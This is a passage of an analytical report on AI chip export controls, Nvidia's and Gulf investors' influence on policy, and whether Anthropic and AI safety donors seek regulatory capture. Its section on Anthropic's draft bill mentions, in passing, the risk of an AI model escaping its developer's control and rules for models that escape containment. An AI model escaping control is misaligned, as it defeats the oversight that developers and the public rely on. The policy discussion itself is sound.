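Agency staff can also face pressure from their own leaders. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve Nvidia's sales to China faster. This does not show that Nvidia asked him to. The president had already announced the sales, so Kessler may have been carrying out the president's policy.

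| Date | Decision | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule limits chip sales to most countries | A threat to sales worldwide |
| April 2025 | The H20 chip needs a licence for China | $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Limits disappear before most take effect |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 | Very few sales, because Beijing discouraged them |
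| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 | No sales for months, then $2.4 billion in one quarter |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips | Possible loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year |

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule a week before it left office. Under it, eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while embargoed countries such as China still could not. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, faced limits on the total computing power they could import. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, BIS presented the rule as a way to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing sales to buyers who accepted security conditions.

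Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule in public, and Microsoft asked for looser limits on friendly countries. Nvidia stood to lose chip sales, while Microsoft and Oracle wanted to build data centres abroad. The three companies argued that countries unable to buy American chips would turn to Huawei. Supporters replied that Chinese companies were already getting chips through third countries, and that the largest AI data centres should be in the United States or allied countries. Anthropic backed the rule and asked for tighter limits on small orders that needed no licence.

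On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of it would have applied. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day. Foreign governments and the industry had both protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new administration also wanted to sell chips to the Gulf. All of these pressures favored dropping the rule, so nobody can isolate the effect of the lobbying.

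The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the diffusion rule on the books for another 18 months, which confused exporters. In guidance dated May 2026, BIS (2026) had to explain that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences wherever they were located, because that requirement was older than the diffusion rule.

### The H20 and a 15 percent payment

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just within earlier American export limits. It was much slower at calculation than Nvidia's best chips but had fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales immediately.

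Shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where seats reportedly cost $1 million, National Public Radio reported that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. The government imposed the restriction within days anyway, so Huang's personal access delayed it only briefly, at most.

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* dates the reversal to three months later. Huang, who had met Trump shortly before, argued that American companies should compete for Chinese developers, who would otherwise learn to build on Huawei's chips. Twenty security specialists and former officials asked the Commerce Department to reconsider, warning that the H20 would help China run advanced models and could support its military.

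Trade talks may also explain the reversal. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons producers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 licences were part of the agreement to restore the supply. Huang's arguments may have made Washington more willing to allow the sales, but it had a reason to do so even without his visit.

In August 2025, Trump said he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue from Chinese sales and Huang had bargained him down to 15. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had stated only that it expected payment, according to Fortune (2025). The arrangement's legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It had little practical effect because Beijing told companies to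 avoid the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. By BIS's measure of processing power, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia had wanted to sell a version of its newer Blackwell chips, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers had talked Trump out of raising those sales with President Xi Jinping in October. Nvidia got less than it wanted, and its opponents in the cabinet also had access to Trump.

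The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. It moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include:

- Exports to China may not delay American customers' orders.
- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
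- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The last condition, that the chips stop in the United States for testing, also helped the government collect its money. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so they count as imports when they arrive, and the government can charge a tariff on them. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes this route as an arrangement between Huang and Trump.

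Huang said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding China's market was "a disservice to our country". David Sacks also supported the sales. They argued on security grounds that Chinese developers' dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage, and that closing the market guarantees Huawei customers.

Many Republicans disagreed. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) found growing private unease behind their public loyalty to Trump. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said with free access to Nvidia's chips, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026)). After a classified briefing in April, he and the House Intelligence Committee's chairman said controls had strengthened America's lead and China was evading them through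 smuggling and remote access, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026).

Mast introduced a bill in December that would require the government to notify Congress before letting companies sell such chips to adversaries, much as it does with large arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. Mast's committee oversees export controls, but the president had made his policy without it. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, according to Roll Call (2026). ArcaMax reported that Sacks endorsed a post that said the bill would handicap Trump and that "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff were behind it.

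Beijing then did more to limit the sales than Congress did. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports a Commerce official's testimony that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February. In May, The Daily Upside reported that China was refusing the chips in order to help domestic makers such as Huawei. Zafar's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia would be "delighted" to serve the market but had ceded it to local companies. By July, exports were still "minimal", according to Kessler's testimony to Congress, reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

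China let in the first limited deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing apparently saw a danger in the dependence on American chips that Huang presented as an advantage for the United States. Its refusal to buy in large numbers weakened the case for selling, because Washington gains no leverage from chips that China doesn't buy.

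In November, Mast used his powers under the 2018 law to publish the licence records, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the records included approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in six months, some for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. But approved chips are not necessarily sold. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its third quarter were $2.4 billion, or about 90,000 chips at an assumed $27,000 each.

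### Huang's resignation and the November rule

Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member on 12 November 2026, and that Kress had become interim chief executive. The new chair, Harvey Jones, has been a venture investor for more than 30 years. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed the resignation to a two-week scandal over alleged spying and affairs. Technopolis News reported that one of the alleged affairs was with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China.

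Four days later, BIS filed its new rule, which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold equals roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and meets certain conditions. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

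This rule threatened far more of Nvidia's revenue than the H200 licences did. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, whereas a full year of H200 sales at the third quarter's rate would bring in less than $10 billion. Kress said demand for newer chips would make up for the loss. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, losing one customer costs it little, so it has less financial reason to fight export controls in a shortage than in a glut.

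Nvidia also stopped shipping H200 chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), although Huang had spent years defending those sales. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company's forecast assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. The board created a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

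The *Wall Street Journal* saw the rule as a sign of the Huang scandal's influence on the administration, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The timing fits, but the *Journal* also called the rule long-awaited, so work on it must have begun earlier. The administration had other reasons to act. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using restricted servers in Thailand, among other things, Stan reported. Democrats had just won Congress, and Morrison Foerster noted that observers expected intense oversight. House Democrats were already asking whether officials had mishandled a chip-diversion case in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

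The announcement points to a dispute within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency rarely mentions that other officials wrote its rule. Officials outside the Commerce Department most likely took over a policy on which Commerce had been more willing to accommodate Nvidia.

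The exemption for American-owned buyers lets Microsoft or Amazon keep importing chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor can. Lobbying over the details is likely to continue, since companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster advised its clients to consider raising concerns directly or through trade associations.

### Nvidia's investments and its allies

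Nvidia's investments help customers buy its chips. Suppose it invests $1 billion in a cloud startup, which spends $600 million of the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent in its third quarter, so the sale would earn it about $450 million before overheads. Nvidia would then own $1 billion of shares at a net cost of about $550 million.

The startup also comes to benefit from policies that help Nvidia. It has bought expensive chips and needs customers to use them, so it gains if anyone may host open-weight models and if governments let data centres expand. Nvidia has gone further with CoreWeave, a cloud company in which it holds shares, and has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell until 2032.

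Reflection AI is the clearest case in which Nvidia's money helped create an ally. The startup first worked on coding agents, but in October 2025 it announced a $2 billion round led by Nvidia and said it would build an American open-weight model to compete with DeepSeek. The following July it signed Nvidia's open letter on open weights. Nvidia may have chosen Reflection because the founders already had this plan, but they could not have carried it out without such funding. Nvidia has now agreed to buy Hugging Face, another signatory, but Hugging Face was defending open models long before the deal.

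Nvidia's investment in Anthropic has not led the company to support chip sales to China. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025. Two months later, Dario Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Export restrictions benefit Anthropic by leaving more chips for it to buy and by limiting its Chinese competitors. This interest far outweighs any pressure a minority shareholder could apply, particularly when other suppliers and investors are eager to replace Nvidia.

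Two of Nvidia's largest customers also opposed the company on exports. In late 2025, Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China. Microsoft and Amazon backed it, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Nvidia and Sacks opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. All three companies are major AI investors, but Microsoft and Amazon were competing for the chips that Nvidia wanted to sell abroad.

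### The Gulf deals and MGX

During Trump's visit in May 2025, Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, as the first of several hundred thousand. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the agreement would be worth $15 billion a year to chipmakers.

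The chips arrived much more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain. G42's limit was about a third of the yearly share that the preliminary agreement had set aside for it.

Security officials worried that the chips, or remote access to them, would reach China. G42 had worked with Huawei before it agreed under American pressure to cut its Chinese ties. Sacks replied that server racks weighing two tons are hard to smuggle and easy to count. He also argued that refusing to sell the chips would push the Gulf towards Huawei. His first point responds to concerns about smuggling but not about remote access, which BIS addressed only in November 2026.

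American investors were also divided over G42's plan for a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle joined the project. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Elon Musk tried to hold up the deal unless his company xAI could take part, and told G42's executives that Trump would not approve it otherwise. Trump approved it without xAI.

The Emirates are also a large investor in American AI. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX, founded in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and was one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. MGX therefore gains if American labs can build in the Gulf, and G42 gains if it can buy chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, chairs both companies.

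MGX also used $2 billion of the Trump family's stablecoin to buy its stake in Binance. Zach Witkoff, a co-founder of the family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial, announced this on 1 May 2025, two weeks before Trump reached Abu Dhabi. His father, Steve Witkoff, was Trump's Middle East envoy and supported giving the Emirates more chips. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump said he had not known about the deal.

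People close to Tahnoon paid President Trump's family while Tahnoon was seeking chips from Trump's government. But the *New York Times* investigated the stablecoin payment and the chip agreement in 2025 and found no evidence that one was explicitly traded for the other. Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and Sacks all had reasons unrelated to crypto to support the deal, and the Emirates had promised enormous investment in the United States. Humain also received chips under the Saudi agreement, though no similar stablecoin payment is known. Still, the payments gave Trump's family a continuing interest in good relations with Tahnoon, whatever the motive for the chip deal.

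### The Entity List and relations with Beijing

The administration has most clearly put diplomacy ahead of export controls in its decisions on the Entity List. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025. The administration then held off because it feared raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, which gave the administration a security reason to list it.

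Investors may have welcomed the delay, since startups use DeepSeek's models, but their lobbying does not explain it well, because the list also covered a memory-chip maker and a hundred other companies. The fear of stifling innovation, which stopped the 2025 plans against Chinese open models, may also have contributed to the delay.

In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China responded with broad controls on rare earths. After Trump met Xi on 30 October, Washington suspended its rule for a year and Beijing suspended its controls. American exporters disliked the rule, but Beijing's control of materials that American factories needed was a much stronger reason to suspend it.

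### Benchmark and Manus

Since January 2025, a US Treasury programme has also regulated American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies. It bans investment in companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or systems intended for military use or mass surveillance. Investors must notify the Treasury when they invest in developers of some smaller systems, starting at 10²³ operations. The rules apply to the company that develops the model, so they may not cover a startup that builds an application on another company's model.

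The venture firm Benchmark tested U.S. limits on investment in Chinese AI in April 2025, when it led a $75 million investment in the company behind Manus, an AI agent created by Chinese founders. The deal valued the company at about $500 million. Benchmark's lawyers reportedly concluded that the limits did not apply because Manus relied on existing models, including Anthropic's, and did not train its own. The Treasury asked questions about the investment but announced no penalty.

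Republican senators accused Benchmark of helping the Chinese government over its investment in the AI company Manus. Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Founders Fund, called such deals "investing into your enemy" and compared them to funding the Soviet space programme, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark's Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). Asparouhov helped found the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together investors and lawmakers who worry about China. Founders Fund also owns shares in the weapons maker Anduril and in SpaceX, which both benefit when Washington treats China as a military rival. He may be sincere, but his firm gives up little by taking this position, whereas Benchmark would have had to give up a promising investment.

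Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion, about four times its valuation when Benchmark invested eight months earlier. That month, Congress also wrote the investment limits into law and told the Treasury to expand them, so a future president cannot simply cancel the programme.

The sale undercut the critics' prediction that American money would strengthen a Chinese competitor, since the startup's technology and staff were going to an American company. Beijing objected for that reason. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it, which put at risk Benchmark's profit on an investment that American rules had allowed.

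## Investors and donors who favour regulation

Some of the people who have campaigned longest for AI regulation own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, and one of the largest donors to AI safety groups was among Anthropic's first investors. David Sacks and Marc Andreessen argue that the leading labs want regulation because it would protect them from competition.

### Shares and grants

Anthropic's seven co-founders, its staff and its outside shareholders have the most money at stake. When Anthropic went public, Menlo Ventures' $25 billion of shares made up less than 2 percent of the company, so each 1 percent was worth more than $12.5 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to Fortune's report on the company's filing to go public. The pledge greatly reduces what they could personally gain from a favourable law, but a founder with a hypothetical 1 percent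 stake would still keep more than $2.5 billion.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the organisation, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since 2025.

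Moskovitz has reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, but if they rise, the nonprofit has more to give away. The founders' pledges may tie funding for AI safety groups to Anthropic's share price on a larger scale, because those groups are likely to receive some of the money.

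Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for AI safety. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The effect on his own investment was uncertain, because a pause would have given Anthropic time to catch up with OpenAI but would also have stopped it from overtaking OpenAI.

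Vinod Khosla's position fits his financial interest more closely. His firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. In March 2024 he argued against open-sourcing the most advanced models, asking Andreessen on X whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project. Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla also criticised California's SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on OpenAI. He therefore wanted limits on a substitute for OpenAI's product but not the bill's duties on OpenAI itself. His stated reason was competition with China, which also worries many people who don't own OpenAI shares.

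### Fellowships and think tanks

Donors concerned about AI safety also pay for policy expertise in Washington. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, for work on AI and biosecurity.

The fellowships have caused more controversy. Open Philanthropy started a technology fellowship in 2021, and a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took it over in 2022. Horizon recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology, places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays many of their salaries. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working in important Senate offices while Congress was considering its first AI laws. Critics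 feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as biased software, to catastrophic risks, and that they would support licensing, which could help OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that fellows worked for their host offices, and that the funders did not tell them which policies to support. That December, *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped fund AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

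The donors' reply addresses the charge that they instruct fellows, but not how the programme selects them. A funder that chooses people who already worry about catastrophic risk does not need to tell them what to say. The fellowship also closely resembles the free help that Hall and Deardorff describe in their theory of lobbying, since it gives an office extra staff time on an issue the office already cares about.

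### How safety rules could protect the leading labs

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sriram Krishnan, then also a White House adviser, said safety groups were using their influence in California to make AI law for the whole country. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it.

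The charge is plausible because fixed compliance costs could weaken the leaders' closest challengers as well as small startups. If audits, testing and security staff cost every covered developer $30 million a year, that would be 6 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.1 percent for OpenAI. The smaller company would have less money to spend on catching up.

Licensing could harm newcomers more than established companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a Senate panel in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Under such a system, a new developer might have to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for training before it knew whether officials would let it sell the result. A company with approved models and a large policy staff would find it easier to predict the agency's decision.

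Some safety duties are also impractical or impossible for open-weight developers to meet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives monitoring users and guaranteeing safeguards as examples. A law that required both could keep open-weight models off the market without mentioning them. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, also warned that a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. As training gets cheaper, smaller firms build models that only the leading firms could build when the law passed.

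### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a federal framework proposed in June, would exempt nearly all startups. Its duties would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small company would therefore stay exempt even if cheaper training let it pass the computing threshold, which answers much of Ball's objection.

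The exemption does not protect every challenger. If Reflection AI spent more than $1 billion of its funding on research, its large models would face the same rules as Anthropic's while it still had far less revenue to pay for compliance. The thresholds do more for the founders in a garage in Andreessen Horowitz's complaint than for a startup that becomes a serious competitor.

Covered developers would have to publish test results and risk reports, hire an independent evaluator, and protect their model weights from theft. The government could block dangerous releases and fine companies based on their worldwide revenue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

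Anthropic has also supported state laws that other developers opposed. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, although Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic had split from other technology companies over a bill requiring independent evaluations every four months. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would free frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, while Anthropic backed a competing bill.

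### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It was weaker than the June framework in several ways. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

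Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft. That bill also sets duties according to a developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explained. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set out the main complaints:

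- Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome checks.
- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
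- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, but Commerce could never set stricter standards as the technology changed.

Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better rules for company security and for models that escape containment. *Transformer*, which published his criticism, belongs to a journalism nonprofit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, so the criticism is some evidence that funding from AI safety donors does not guarantee friendly treatment of Anthropic.

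The draft doesn't fit Sacks's version of the capture charge well. A company trying to keep out newcomers would want demanding, expensive audits and a licensing agency, and this bill has neither. Its weaknesses would protect Anthropic from the government. The clause about other agencies, for instance, would probably have prevented the export controls that forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. This is still self-interest, but it is closer to Stigler's theory than to Sacks's charge.

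Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had written the draft because lawmakers wanted to see its ideas as legislation. He said it left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some ideas were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Lawmakers may treat such a draft as the starting point for a compromise. Cimino also promised to rewrite the preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

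Anthropic's views already had influence in the Senate. In July, the financial news service Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company had put a bipartisan AI bill on hold.

### The November proposals and their cost to Anthropic

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which made stronger proposals than the October draft. He called for a law built on risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower development overall. He still opposed a pause.

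| Issue | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Independent evaluators, with standards to be developed | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| Who can stop a model | The government | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, through a set procedure |
| State laws | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | States mostly free to go further |
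| Required delay | None | None | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

Several of the November provisions would cost Anthropic money or delay its work. The government could block internal use of a model as well as its sale, which would slow research. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wrote that obeying the new law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A lab that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite. Ball's 2025 paper, for example, proposed that developers who accepted private oversight be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

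Anthropic immediately adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It can still sell the model during that time, so it probably loses little revenue directly. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a rapid advance, and that the proposed legal wait would delay it by about two months. He estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much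 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise inadequate. Waiting 14 days for each of the six further model generations he assumed would add only 84 days.

Investors did not appear to see the plan as a threat to Anthropic's value. Its shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. That rise would have been worth about $2.2 billion to Menlo. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests shareholders thought the cost was small or expected competitors to bear it too.

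The wording of a legally required wait would determine which companies it put at a disadvantage. If the wait covered only models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, it would slow the leader while followers caught up. If it covered each company's best model, it would slow everyone and might help whichever company was ahead when the law took effect. Amodei's phrase, a model with "significantly greater capabilities", could fit either rule.

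### The antitrust suit

An agreed slowdown could also be profitable. Each lab spends heavily on training partly because its rivals do, so if all of them slowed together, they could save money without losing customers to each other. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this kind of theory. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Earlier that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower progress, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed him.

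American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, but any company may slow down on its own. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs who allege such an agreement must offer facts that suggest one, beyond similar behaviour by rivals. Companies may also jointly lobby for a law that reduces competition. Public essays calling for legislation are therefore weak grounds for a suit, and private talks about pausing would be stronger grounds. If the suit survives the early motions, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal messages, which would reveal more about motives than any public statement.

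Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### Protection or conviction

Anthropic could be protecting its position even if no one there is lying. Many of its proposals describe its existing practices, some of which California and New York already require. Anthropic had also let outside evaluators into the company before Amodei asked for a law requiring every frontier lab to do so. Such rules cost Anthropic little and may force competitors to change. Mandatory tests could also keep Chinese open-weight models out of the American market.

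Safety is also good for business. Amodei writes that job candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes do the same. He now wants to slow down while his company is among the leaders. People tend to believe arguments that suit them, and Anthropic's staff and shareholders have a financial interest worth billions of dollars in believing this one.

One argument that Amodei is sincere is that he has held these views for a long time. He worked on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, points out that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and once it was leading. If he had made them only to protect a lead, he would have started after the company had one. In 2025 Anthropic opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the administration supported,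 and drew public attacks from Sacks.

Anthropic has not publicly asked for a ban on open weights, immunity from lawsuits or a licence that only large labs could obtain, though these would have been easier ways for it to protect itself. It also sells its models to many of the startups that expensive rules would hurt, which gives it a commercial reason to keep them exempt.

The October draft is the strongest evidence against the view that Anthropic's support for regulation is purely sincere, because Anthropic wrote it for private use and it was weaker than the company's public position. The November essay fixed several of the draft's faults, but only after the leak. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the new proposals met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Anthropic's public backing for a bill that kept full liability and let states go further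 would be better evidence of its priorities than either document.

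## Evidence on whether money changes positions and policy

An investment shapes AI policy only if it changes what the investor argues for and this in turn changes what officials decide. Researchers know little about how a stake affects an investor's opinions, because funds rarely publish what they own. Political scientists have spent decades measuring what lobbying and donations achieve, though mostly outside AI.

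### Investors who buy what they already believe in

Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz defends open models, and his firm owns companies that depend on them. The holdings could explain his position, but a belief that open models will succeed could explain both. An investor with that belief would buy companies that build on open models and would also think that restricting them is a mistake.

Suppose 50 of 100 investors expect open models to win and 50 expect closed labs to win, and each already supports policies that favor the side they expect to win. If 90 of them invest accordingly, a researcher who later compares portfolios with policy positions will find that 90 support policies that suit their holdings, even though investing changed no one's views.

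Belief and financial interest can also reinforce each other. Because private stakes are hard to sell, a partner who invested out of conviction may still own the shares years later. Changing their mind would then mean arguing against their own fund and the founders it backed, so the stake makes the belief harder to give up even though it did not create it.

### What technology founders think about regulation

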